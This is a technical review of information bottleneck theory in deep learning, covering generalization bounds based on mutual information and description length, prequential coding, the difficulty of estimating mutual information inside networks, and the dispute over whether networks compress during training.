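The proof by Kawaguchi and colleagues begins with a typical set of representation values, which together have nearly all the probability. They split the generalization gap into a part from inputs whose representations fall inside this set and a part from the rest. The probability of falling outside is at most about 1/√n and the loss is bounded, so the outside part is also at most about 1/√n. The inside part depends on how far the frequencies of the typical values in the training data stray from their true probabilities. They bound this by √(log N)/√n, where N is the number of typical values. N is at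 most about 2^(I(X;Z|Y) + C) for some constant C, so this upper limit on N makes log N at most about linear in I(X;Z|Y).

For an encoder trained on the same data as the rest of the network, the second theorem replaces I(X;Z|Y) with

I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder; S),

where S is the training set. The added term measures how much the encoder has learned from the particular examples it saw. The encoder with the stored photographs contains the entire training set, so this term grows at least in proportion to n, and the bound correctly promises nothing.

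The bound holds for every layer, so one can use the layer that gives the smallest value. The two terms trade off because later layers usually keep less information about the input, but the encoder leading up to them includes more trained weights and so contains more information about the training set.

Kawaguchi and colleagues write that controlling the information bottleneck is "not the only or necessary way" to control generalization error. An upper bound on this error can't show that compression is necessary, though Tishby and Zaslavsky had drawn that conclusion from theirs.

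The strength of the theorems' guarantees depends on the hidden factors. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, object that one factor may grow exponentially with the number of bits in the representation, and that the proof seems to avoid this only by assuming that the sizes of certain terms decrease quickly enough. They also question whether the encoder term stays bounded as the training set grows.

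A simple case supports the objection about the exponential factor. Suppose a fixed encoder gives each photograph one of 2^20 equally likely codes, and the labels are coin flips unrelated to the codes. With 50,000 training examples, few codes occur twice. A decoder that memorizes the label of each code it sees will be wrong on about 1 percent of the training data and 50 percent of new data. The superfluous information is 20 bits, so with all hidden factors set to 1 and the constant term dropped, the bound would be about 0.017. The true gap is about 0.49, so the hidden factors must make the bound nearly 30 times larger. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as n grows while the representation stays fixed. But for a decoder that is free to memorize, the exponential dependence on extra bits remains in the hidden factors.

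### Correlations with the generalization gap

Kawaguchi and colleagues also tested whether the quantities in their bound predict the generalization gap. They first trained 216 small networks, using 50 training points each, to sort points in a plane into five classes. They varied the network's width, the training data and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). During training, they held an estimate of I(X;Z) at about half the level it would otherwise have reached. They discarded 36 networks that fitted the training data poorly. They then trained 540 residual networks, a standard design for images, on samples of 15,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, with no constraint on information.

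The table gives each measure's correlation with the gap in loss. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. For CIFAR-10, the rows about representations use the layer with the smallest value.

| Measure | Small networks | CIFAR-10 networks |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z) | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Superfluous information | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Information about the training set in all the weights | 0.01 | 0.25 |
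| Superfluous information plus the encoder term | 0.41 | 0.84 |

The sum does best in both columns, as the theorem suggests, but its advantage is fragile. For the small networks, Kawaguchi and colleagues had to rescale the encoder term to the same average size as the superfluous information, because the sum otherwise had a correlation of 0.02. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the advantage nearly disappears under rank correlation. The average of I(X;Z) over the layers has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap, and the best version of the sum has 0.86.

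The networks' training loss, which can be computed without information theory, had a correlation of −0.84 with the generalization gap on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy ranged from 54 to 100 percent, so the measures may largely reflect how closely each network fitted its training data. A network that has learned little has a small gap because it does badly on both training and test data. Networks with larger gaps tended to make fewer test errors (a correlation of −0.59), although their test loss was higher. Choosing the network with the smallest gap would therefore tend to give a less accurate one.

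The estimates also show how far the bound is from practical use. For the network with the lowest test loss, Kawaguchi and colleagues estimate that the superfluous information falls from about 57,800 at the input to 5,300 at the last hidden layer, while the encoder term rises from about 3,700 after the first convolution to 5.8 million. The sum of the two is smallest after the first convolution, at about 21,500. With 15,000 training examples, the main term of the bound is already about 1 there, before any hidden factors. These are loose upper estimates that depend on how much noise the researchers assume, so the true values may be much smaller. Taken at face value, though, they mean that compression in this network's later layers does not improve the bound.

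In another set of small networks, I(X;Z) had a correlation of 0.30 with the generalization gap after ordinary training, but −0.04 when training included a bottleneck penalty. Kawaguchi and colleagues found that adding the encoder term raised the latter correlation to only about 0.08. A measure that predicts the gap across ordinary networks may therefore stop predicting it once designers optimize for that measure.

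### Description length in place of mutual information

Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure for bounding generalization error. It can be infinite for a network that computes continuous values without noise, and it ignores how simple the encoder is. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 above some threshold. A classifier that learns a threshold has little room to overfit, and the gap between its training and test error shrinks quickly with more data. If the threshold is one half, its output has 1 bit of information about the input. The output of a classifier that cuts the same range into a million equal pieces and labels them alternately also has 1 bit, though a classifier with that many adjustable cuts could fit almost any small training set.

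Another proposal is to measure how many bits it takes to describe the representations of the training inputs and an equal number of test inputs together. The code may depend on the inputs, their labels and the encoder, but it has to treat all inputs with the same label alike, so it can't give a representation a shorter description just because it comes from a training example. If the encoder treats training and test inputs differently, this restriction makes the description longer.

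Suppose the cat and dog example has equal numbers of cats and dogs, with n photographs in the training set and n in the test set. An encoder that outputs the correct label for every photograph takes no bits per photograph to describe, since the code can state that each cat has the value "cat" and each dog the value "dog". The encoder that stores the training photographs outputs the wrong value for half of the test photographs, which is a quarter of the total. The code has to specify which ones without knowing which photographs are new. This takes about 0.81 bits per photograph, or 1.62n bits in all. The mutual information can be 1 bit for both encoders, even though their description lengths differ by about 1.62n bits.

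For K classes, Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that the expected gap is at most

2√[(2 × description length + K + 2) / n],

with the description length in natural units of about 1.44 bits. This holds for any decoder. For the encoder that is always right, it gives about 0.018 with 50,000 examples. For the one with the stored photographs, it gives about 3, which is again no guarantee.

The bound can also handle continuous representations. To calculate it, one replaces the network with a slightly altered version that has a shorter description, then adds the resulting change in the gap to the bound. The alteration is used only in this calculation, and the decoder still receives the original representation. If the representations form tight clusters, describing each by the center of its cluster adds little to the bound. The bound therefore connects geometric compression to generalization in a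 way that mutual information does not.

*Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2025) improves the bound for networks with no training errors. For these networks, the gap is at most about the description length divided by n, without the earlier bound's square root, plus terms that are small for large datasets. If the description length is 0.01 per training example, the earlier bound is about 0.28 and the new one about 0.01.

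They also state that experiments have found no consistent relation between mutual information and the generalization gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues did find positive correlations in most of their tests, though not under a bottleneck penalty.

The 2025 paper turns the description length into a training penalty that pulls the representations of each class toward a few clusters, whose positions are also learned during training. A small network on CIFAR-10 reached 61.2 percent accuracy without a penalty, 62.6 percent with a standard bottleneck penalty and 68.1 percent with the new one. For a larger network on CIFAR-100, the figures were 45.4, 45.8 and 49.7 percent. These are the best results over a range of penalty strengths, averaged over five runs. They show that the penalty is useful but don't test the theorem, whose description length includes test inputs unavailable during training.

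### Prequential coding

Description length can also apply to a network's weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connects it to the encoder term in Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound. The average description length of the weights is an upper limit on that term, provided the weights have finite precision, as they do on a computer. This is because the encoder term, I(encoder; S), measures the information the encoder shares with the training set S, which can't exceed the encoder's entropy. The weights determine the encoder, so its entropy is at most that of the weights, and no code for the weights can have an average length below their entropy.

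Yang and colleagues conclude that a network whose weights have a short description is also compressive in the sense of the revised bottleneck theory. Their argument does not establish this, because it covers only the encoder term. A layer that copies its input, for example, has weights with a short description but keeps all the superfluous information.

The obvious way to write down the weights, at 32 bits each, would take tens of millions of bits for a network with a million weights. Yang and colleagues avoid this with prequential coding, which never transmits the weights. Imagine a sender who has the labels of a training set and a receiver who has only the images. They agree beforehand on the network's design, its starting weights and every detail of the training procedure. They then proceed as follows:

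1. The sender transmits the labels of a first small block of images without a model. With ten equally likely classes, this costs 3.32 bits per label.
2. Both sides train the network on that block. Because they follow the same procedure, they end up with identical networks.
3. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the labels of the next block, so better predictions cost fewer bits.
4. Both sides train on all the labels sent so far, and repeat the process until none are left.

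The receiver ends up with all the labels and can also reproduce the final network. The prequential regret is the total number of bits sent minus the number needed to encode the same labels using the final network's predictions. Informally, it is the number of extra bits needed to learn the network along the way.

For example, suppose there are 15,000 labels. A network that only memorizes does no better than chance on each new block, so the sender needs 3.32 bits for every label. If the final network fits all the labels perfectly, the regret is about 49,800 bits. A network that learns the correct rule from the first 1,000 labels and predicts the rest perfectly has a regret of about 3,300 bits.

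Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the weights, under a code based on how the weights vary when the images stay the same and the labels change. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone would who knew the images, the final weights and how the training procedure behaves. They say that this assumption fails when a network underfits or when its weights nearly identify the labels, and that they can't check it directly. They expect it to hold because many sets of labels typically lead to the same weights, but that seems doubtful, since changing a single label would normally change at least some weights slightly.

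They then derive a bound on the number of test errors, but it always allows a test error of 100 percent, even if the regret is zero. The code behind the bound has to specify which examples were in the training set as well as the weights. The theorem therefore excludes a given number of test errors only if a random split would divide the errors that unevenly between the training and test sets with a probability below 1/N, where N is the number of possible splits. Every split has a probability of exactly 1/N, including one in which the network gets every test example wrong, so the probability is never below 1/N.

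The experimental results are stronger. Yang and colleagues repeated the 540 CIFAR-10 training configurations and found a correlation of 0.92 between the regret and the gap in loss, compared with 0.84 for Kawaguchi and colleagues' sum. The comparison isn't quite even, because they left out networks with training accuracy below 85 percent and took the earlier figures as published. On CIFAR-100, they trained 99 residual networks with different depths, weight decay and dropout, and found correlations above 0.9. Three of these networks, which had all fitted less than a quarter of their training labels, had a negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length.

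A simpler explanation for these correlations is that the regret includes the network's loss on new data, because the sender encodes each block before the network has trained on it. Per example, the regret is the average loss on these unseen blocks minus the final training loss, and the generalization gap is the loss on unseen test data minus the same training loss. The two should therefore rise and fall together whether or not short descriptions make networks generalize.

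## Measuring information inside a network

To test the claim that networks compress, researchers have to track I(X;Z) during training. In most ordinary networks, though, its exact value is either infinite or constant throughout training. If a plotted curve falls, the fall usually comes from the estimation method, and its meaning depends on that method.

### Why the exact value does not change

Suppose the input X is a real number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and a neuron computes Z = tanh(X). This function is one-to-one, so Z determines X exactly. Each binary digit of X carries one bit, and X has infinitely many digits, so I(X;Z) is infinite.

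*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that I(X;Z) is also infinite in a whole network, for almost every choice of weights, if the inputs vary continuously and the network has no randomness. The theorem covers several common activation functions (the functions that neurons apply to their weighted inputs), including tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. It holds even for a layer with very few neurons, because their outputs can store information in arbitrarily many decimal places. With ordinary ReLU, the information is finite for some weights, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero and so can map a whole range of inputs to the same output.

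An alternative is to treat the dataset as if it contained every possible input, each equally likely. A deterministic network computes one Z for each X, so H(Z|X) is zero and I(X;Z) equals H(Z). For almost all weights, each example has a different Z, so H(Z) is the logarithm of the number of examples, which is 12 bits for 4,096 examples and about 13.3 bits for 10,000. I(Z;Y) is also constant, at I(X;Y). An exact information plane would therefore show every layer at the same point throughout training.

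Amjad and Geiger conclude that estimates of an infinite I(X;Z) reflect the estimator and the dataset more than the true value.

### Bins and kernels

In their 2017 experiments, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and kept only the bin numbers. Their estimate of I(X;Z) is the entropy of these bin numbers, which depends on how many bins the examples occupy and how evenly they are spread across them.

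*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates how estimates of I(X;Z) depend on bin size, using 512 examples from four equally common classes and a layer of two neurons. The layer maps each example to a point in a plane, and the bins form a grid over that plane. The exact I(X;Z) is 9 bits regardless of bin size.

| Size of the bins | Estimated I(X;Z) in bits | Estimated I(Z;Y) in bits |
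|---|---|---|
| Every point has its own bin | 9 | 2 |
| Every class forms a cluster with its own bin | 2 | 2 |
| All points share one bin | 0 | 0 |

The first row is also misleading about the labels. If every point has its own bin, the estimated I(Z;Y) is at its maximum even for an untrained network with random labels.

Moving the points can change the estimate, just as resizing the bins does. Suppose the 512 points fill a grid of 16 by 16 bins, with two points in each, which gives an estimate of 8 bits. If training makes every output a quarter as large, the points fill only 4 by 4 bins and the estimate drops to 4 bits. No information is lost, since the next layer could undo the shrinking by multiplying its inputs by four.

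In geometric compression, representations shrink or cluster in space. Its extreme form in classifiers is neural collapse, in which all inputs of a class map to nearly one point in the last hidden layer and the points for different classes are equally far apart. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) measure geometric compression by dividing the spread within the classes of each pair by the squared distance between their centers. This ratio detects clustering but not shrinking, because shrinking a whole layer leaves it unchanged. Even a nearly complete collapse need not lower the exact I(X;Z) if the points remain distinct.

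Binned estimates depend on the researcher's choices. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) repeated the 2017 measurements with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened out at the exact value of 12 bits. The number of neurons also limits the estimate, which can't exceed the number of neurons times the logarithm of the number of bins. Geiger cites a network in which a layer of two neurons had a lower estimate than the layer of twelve after it. The data processing inequality rules this out for true mutual information.

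ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so it is unclear what range the bins should cover. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, redraws the bins for each layer and epoch (one pass through the training data) so that each bin holds an equal share of the values. The same ReLU network shows more compression with these bins than with fixed ones. Redrawing the bins removes the effect of shrinking, but Geiger finds the results hard to interpret because the bins are narrowest where the points are densest.

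Binning can also miss clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues measured a convolutional network for handwritten digits with only two bins per neuron. The information estimate stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training, because a wide layer has so many combinations of bins that nearly every image gets its own. Yet the distances between images showed that the later layers had grouped the images by class.

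A kernel density estimate replaces the grid with a bell-shaped blur around each point. In effect, it measures how well someone could identify the input from a blurred copy of Z, although the network computes with the unblurred values. If two equally likely inputs have representations ten standard deviations of the blur apart, the blurs barely overlap and the estimate is 1 bit. If the layer's values then shrink to a tenth of their size, the bounds that Geiger quotes put the estimate between 0.09 and 0.32 bits, even though the two points are still distinct.

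Too wide a blur or too little data can also distort the label axis, I(Z;Y). Geiger mentions a network with 96.9 percent accuracy on handwritten digits for which the kernel estimate of I(Z;Y) was about 1 bit. Fano's inequality, which links accuracy to information, implies that this accuracy on ten equally common digits requires at least 3.0 bits.

### Noise and rounding inside the network

Another approach is to change the network so that it actually loses information. Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement. I(X;Z) is then finite and depends on the weights. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters still distinguishable despite the noise.

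"Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks" uses a single tanh neuron to show that whether compression appears during training can depend on how much noise is added to the neuron's output. The neuron receives four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 from one class and 3 from the other. As training increases the neuron's weight, the four outputs first spread out, and then the three from the same class bunch together near −1. With a noise level of 0.01, the information the noisy output carries about the input rises, then dips as these three outputs merge. With much more noise, the three are indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rises as the two classes separate.

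A little noise does not change a network much. A digit classifier made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 at a noise level of 0.1, but 2,200 at 0.5. The main difficulty is that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For a network with at most ten neurons per hidden layer, the theorem of Goldfeld and colleagues required 4 billion samples to keep the expected error below about 1.2 bits. They used 4 million, after checking that more did not change the results.

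Many networks already contain randomness in the form of dropout, but the usual kind doesn't make the mutual information between X and Z finite. There is always some chance that dropout switches no neurons off, which leaves Z an exact function of X, and that chance is enough to make the mutual information infinite. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) prove this in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* and call any finite estimate for such a network "infinitely wrong".

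They also prove that, under mild conditions, I(X;Z) is finite in networks with Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each output by a random number centered on 1. This noise is proportional to the output, so shrinking the whole layer leaves the information unchanged. The measured value applies only while dropout is on, and engineers normally switch it off after training. In the same networks, their estimator showed compression, but binning did not. They suggest that either the compression was not geometric or binning had too few samples.

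Rounding also makes the information finite. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, rounded each neuron's output to one of 256 levels during training and passed only the rounded value to the next layer. The entropy of a layer's outputs on the dataset can then be computed exactly, and any loss of information happens in the network itself. Binning instead rounds the outputs afterwards, which discards digits that the network still uses.

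Some networks are still hard to measure. In Lorenzen and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, networks with accuracy above 95 percent lost so little information that only the last layer was distinguishable from the rest. The researchers obtained a more informative plot only by narrowing one layer to two neurons, which limited accuracy to about 90 percent.

### Bounds and shortcuts

Variational methods replace an unknown distribution with a simpler one that a computer can handle. In a network with noise, a chosen distribution q can replace the overall distribution of Z. The divergence of Z's distribution given an input from q, averaged over inputs, equals I(X;Z) plus the divergence of the overall distribution from q. This average is therefore an upper bound on I(X;Z), but it can fall during training just because q fits the overall distribution better. The 2026 paper by Adilova and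 colleagues uses a version of this bound for I(X;Z|Y), with a separate q for each class, and trains each q alongside the network to keep the gap small.

For the label, H(Y) minus the log loss of any decoder is a lower bound on I(Z;Y) and, like V-information, depends on the decoder.

In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) compress the data with an autoencoder before measuring mutual information. An autoencoder is a network that reduces its input to fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. If the compression is reversible, the mutual information does not change. They show that irreversible compression can discard any amount of it, because an autoencoder keeps whatever reduces the reconstruction error. For example, suppose images vary greatly in brightness and one faint, independent mark determines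 the label. The one-number summary with the lowest reconstruction error would record the brightness and contain no information about the label.

### How many samples an estimate needs

In a binary network, each neuron outputs only 0 or 1, so a layer of d neurons has 2ᵈ possible patterns. The plug-in estimate, the simplest estimate of I(X;Z), calculates the entropy from the patterns' frequencies in the sample. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, work out when this is reliable. By the rule they use, the number of samples must grow roughly as k²/(log k)², where k is the number of patterns. About 800 samples are enough for seven neurons, and 10,000 for about ten.

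The estimate saturates in wider layers. N samples can contain at most N different patterns, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ N, about 13.3 bits for 10,000 samples. Nothnagel and Geiger tested this with 1,000 random strings of up to 20 bits. The estimate became too low at about seven or eight bits and levelled off near 10 bits, while the true entropy of strings of fair bits rose to 20.

Saturation can hide most of a real change. If a layer goes from 2²⁰ equally likely patterns to 2¹⁴, it loses 6 bits, but an estimate from 10,000 samples would fall by only about half a bit.

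Nothnagel and Geiger applied the same rule to earlier studies. One used 60,000 samples to plot layers of 20 binary neurons, which have about a million possible patterns. The rule requires nearly 3 billion samples. They calculate that a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples for a layer of eight neurons with 256 levels each, as in the work of Lorenzen and colleagues. A layer that uses few of its possible patterns needs far fewer samples, but researchers can't know beforehand whether a layer does this. The criticism doesn't affect Lorenzen and colleagues' results on a synthetic problem with 4,096 possible inputs, because they measured every input.

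No estimator can avoid the sampling problem entirely. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider methods that, for any distribution, return a value below the true mutual information with 99 percent confidence. They prove that, with at least 96 percent probability, such a method returns no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples, or about 34 bits from 10,000 samples. A lower bound of 100 bits would require roughly 90 trillion samples.

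The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. If 10,000 samples contain no repeats, the variable probably has many millions of possible values, because with fewer, some would probably have repeated. But the sample would look the same whether there were a billion values or a billion billion. The data therefore support a guarantee only up to about the logarithm of N², where N is the number of samples.

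This limit applies to MINE, a popular method that trains a network to score true pairs of values above shuffled ones. Its developers claimed that a moderate number of samples was enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in their proof. The limit does not apply to methods that use known facts about the distribution, such as the amount of noise. It also matters little for I(Z;Y), which is at most 3.32 bits for ten classes.

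McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up a guaranteed bound and estimating two entropies separately, with one model that predicts Z from X and another that predicts Z without X. The difference between their losses estimates I(X;Z). Each loss tends to be higher than the entropy it estimates, so the difference can be too high or too low.

### Questions to ask of an information curve

- Does the network itself contain noise or rounding? If not, a falling curve probably shows geometric compression.
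- Would the curve move if every output in the layer were half as large? With fixed bins or a fixed blur it could, so the size of the outputs should appear next to it.
- Does the fall persist with other bin sizes or noise levels?
- How close is the curve to the logarithm of the number of samples? A flat line there may conceal large changes.
- Is the estimated I(Z;Y) high enough for the network's accuracy, and do later layers ever appear to gain information?
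- If the curve is a bound, how large is the gap, and did it change during training?
- Do two conflicting studies use the same estimator? If not, Geiger points out, their plots show different things despite having the same axis labels, and the conflict may be only apparent.

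## Observing small networks during training

The claim that networks compress by themselves comes from experiments on a small artificial task. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) used 12-bit inputs, where each bit marks one of 12 evenly spread points on a sphere as on or off. Rotating the sphere doesn't change the label's probabilities, so the 4,096 possible inputs fall into 64 groups of inputs that are rotations of one another. For a labeling rule with this symmetry, the group an input belongs to is a minimal sufficient statistic. It has at most 6 bits of entropy, compared with 12 for the full input, so a network could discard half of the input's information without losing any about the label.

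Their networks had up to seven layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, and used the tanh activation function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, and did not penalize large weights. They repeated the training 50 times, each time with new starting weights and a new random sample of 85 percent of the inputs. Throughout training, they estimated I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) for each layer with 30 bins per neuron, using all 4,096 inputs, including those left out of training.

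### The two-phase claim

The estimates moved in two stages. Estimated I(Z;Y) rose in every layer during a fitting phase of a few hundred epochs. Estimated I(X;Z) then fell slowly for most of the remaining 10,000 epochs, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the compression phase. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended near the same points on the information plane. The training objective did not reward compression, yet most of the training time seemed to go into it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

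Even in these experiments, compression did not always help. When the networks trained on only 5 percent of the inputs, or about 205 examples, the compression phase also reduced the information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed these networks' overfitting largely to compression.

They proposed that noise in the training procedure was the cause. Early in training, the gradients (the directions in which each batch pushes the weights) mostly agree, so the weights move steadily toward lower error. Around epoch 350, the differences between batch gradients became larger than the average gradient. From then on, in their account, the weights move randomly among settings that keep the training error low. This random walk spreads out as widely as the error allows, which maximizes the entropy of the weights. They argued that this also maximizes H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the input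 that remains once a layer's output is known. Since H(X) is fixed, I(X;Z) must then be as low as possible.

The same account offered an explanation of why deep networks train faster. A network with one hidden layer still had little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while a network with six hidden layers had nearly all of it at the output within 400 epochs. If the time needed to compress by random wandering grows exponentially with the number of bits removed, splitting the compression among layers is faster. For example, if each bit doubles the time, removing 10 bits in one layer takes 1,024 steps, but removing 2 bits in each of five layers takes 5 × 4 = 20.

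Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the same two phases with a second artificial rule. For handwritten digits, they checked only that the gradients became noisy, and argued that this was enough for compression to occur. They concluded that compression could explain the success of deep learning if the findings held for networks and tasks in general.

### Saturation, ReLU and full-batch training

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019, first presented in 2018) tested each part of this account. They reran the original code and obtained the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the more common activation function in practice, their 100-bin estimate of I(X;Z) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a kernel density estimate. The tanh networks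 compressed, while the ReLU networks did so only in the output layer, which used a different activation function.

They traced the difference to saturation, which means that a neuron's output sits on one of the flat parts of its activation function. Suppose a single tanh neuron receives an input X from a standard normal distribution and multiplies it by a weight w. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, the estimated information depends on w as follows:

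| Weight w | Where the outputs lie | Estimated I(X;Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | In the two bins next to zero | 1.00 |
| 1 | Spread over all 30 bins | 4.9 |
| 100 | Almost all in the two end bins | 1.15 |

A network usually starts with small weights, which grow as it learns to make firm predictions. The estimate therefore rises and then falls, although one could recover X exactly from the output at any of these weights. A ReLU neuron maps the negative half of its inputs to zero, but it spreads the positive half over more bins as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

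Saxe and colleagues also challenged the claim that noise in training causes compression. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step and so has no random differences between batches. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. They also identified a gap in the theoretical argument, which is that maximizing the entropy of the weights does not, in general, maximize H(X|Z). The entropy of the weights describes how much the final weights vary from one training run to another, while H(X|Z) describes uncertainty about the input to one finished network.

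Saxe and colleagues avoided bins by studying linear networks, in which each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian, so are the outputs of every layer, and adding Gaussian noise to those outputs makes I(X;Z) finite and exactly computable. They added this noise only in the calculation. With noise of variance 1, a neuron whose output has variance s² carries ½ log₂(1 + s²) bits, which increases as the weights grow. They trained the networks to imitate another linear network from noisy examples. Some generalized well and others overfitted badly, but none compressed. A tanh network trained on 30 percent of the 12-bit inputs, however, kept compressing while it overfitted.

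These linear tasks left little to discard, because every input was equally variable and equally likely to matter. In a further experiment, 30 inputs affected the target and 70 were noise. The hidden layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, even though its total information about the input increased. The fall happened while the network was still learning from the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase. This result is more favorable to minimality than the rest of the paper, because it shows that a network can discard irrelevant information without a visible drop in I(X;Z).

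### The answer to the criticism

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded while the critical paper was still under public review. In their reply, quoted by Lorenzen and colleagues, they wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. A third group then used its own estimator and reported both phases in a ReLU network like the disputed one.

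Shwartz-Ziv (2022) gives a fuller answer in his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. Saxe and colleagues had used one range of bins for all layers and epochs, based on the largest output any neuron ever produced. ReLU outputs differ greatly between layers, so Shwartz-Ziv argued that the bins or noise must be adjusted to each layer at each point in training.

The objection to fixed bins is fair. If one layer's outputs reach 100 and another's never exceed 1, 100 equal bins across the full range put everything in the second layer into a single bin, and its estimated information is zero. But adjusting the bins gives a measure of how clustered the outputs are relative to their current spread, not the true information, which is infinite or constant in these networks. Even with adjusted bins, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* found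 that compression in ReLU networks depended on the starting weights, and Geiger notes that it did not appear on average.

Shwartz-Ziv also cites Goldfeld and colleagues as finding compression with ReLU on the original task, but they reported almost none. The dispute over estimating information in ReLU networks does not affect the full-batch result, which also held for tanh networks.

### Noisy and rounded networks

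Goldfeld and colleagues trained their noisy networks on the 12-bit task and found that compression can be real. In one tanh network, they tracked a layer of three neurons, whose outputs can be plotted as points in a cube. I(X;Z) rose until about epoch 28 as the points spread out along a curve. It fell from about epoch 80 as points from the same class clustered together, and fell further as saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube.

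They then trained the same network with a penalty that keeps the neurons' weight vectors close to unit length and at right angles to each other. Most neurons no longer saturated, no tight clusters formed, and compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Accuracy on new inputs was 98 percent, compared with 97 percent for the network that compressed. The compressing network's test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while the other network's did not. This shows that the task did not require compression, though a single comparison can't show that compression is harmful.

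Compression can have causes other than saturation. A linear version of the network, which reached only 89 percent accuracy, also compressed because its narrowing layers projected the inputs into fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues did not compress. In the ReLU version, many outputs gathered at zero while others grew large and positive, and the two effects roughly cancelled, so I(X;Z) stayed almost flat.

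Goldfeld and colleagues also computed the binned estimate for these noisy networks. It differed in value from the actual mutual information but rose and fell at about the same times. They concluded that the earlier experiments had tracked a real change, the clustering of inputs by class, which researchers had mistaken for a loss of information.

Lorenzen and colleagues trained their rounded networks on the same task, repeating each experiment 50 times. The output layer compressed in both the tanh and the ReLU networks. The only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh networks. In the ReLU networks, the last hidden layer gained a little information after about 1,800 epochs.

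When each neuron had 16 levels instead of 256, the information planes looked more like the original binned ones, but the networks fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues inferred that coarse binning misses information that the network needs. Their digit network with a two-neuron layer showed small compression phases, even though it used ReLU. They had hoped to settle the controversy but acknowledged that they had not, because whether compression appears depends on the network.

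### The state of the evidence around 2021

Geiger's review, as revised in 2021, tabulates 20 lines of work that followed networks on the information plane. Compression appeared in 6, was absent in 5, and was inconsistent in 9. Six included claims against a causal link between compression and generalization, 1 included claims on both sides, and at least 2 supported the link, including the original 2017 paper. Shwartz-Ziv, who co-wrote that paper, also worked with a different co-author on one of the studies that found no compression and disputed the link, which examined networks of infinite width.

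These counts don't settle the question, because the studies used different estimators and so measured different things. The few networks with discrete outputs provide better evidence, since clustering in space can't be mistaken for a loss of information there. Their results still differed. In one study of binary networks, information about the input fell while information about the label rose, with no separate compression phase. Another study used neurons that switched on and off at random, with probabilities set by the network. The researchers could calculate I(X;Z) exactly, and it rose throughout training. It did not fall even when they added a penalty meant to encourage compression.

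Geiger found the case against a causal link more convincing than the case for one, and concluded that good generalization does not seem to require a minimal sufficient statistic. He still considered the information plane useful for picturing how representations move and cluster during training.

### The 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger revisited the question in 2026 by training 375 networks, three for each of 125 configurations. The fully connected hidden layers had binary outputs, and they mainly analyzed layers of at most ten neurons, where their estimates of I(X;Z) are reliable. The tasks were the original 12-bit problem, handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10. They also varied the strength of weight decay.

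They summarized each layer by a compression factor:

(peak I(X;Z) − average I(X;Z) over the last 50 epochs) / peak I(X;Z).

A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 has a compression factor of 25 percent. Some compression appeared on every dataset, and the factor was at least 25 percent in a large majority of the experiments. In one network that classified digits with 96.8 percent accuracy, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. This suggests that the layer had reduced the images to little more than one pattern per digit.

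This supports the claim that networks often compress, but only partly supports the claim that training has two phases. The compression factor is positive whenever information ends below its peak, no matter when it fell. In the three networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plot in detail, the peak came in the first epoch. The digit network compressed mostly within a hundred epochs, and a photograph classifier lost information about the input faster than it gained information about the label.

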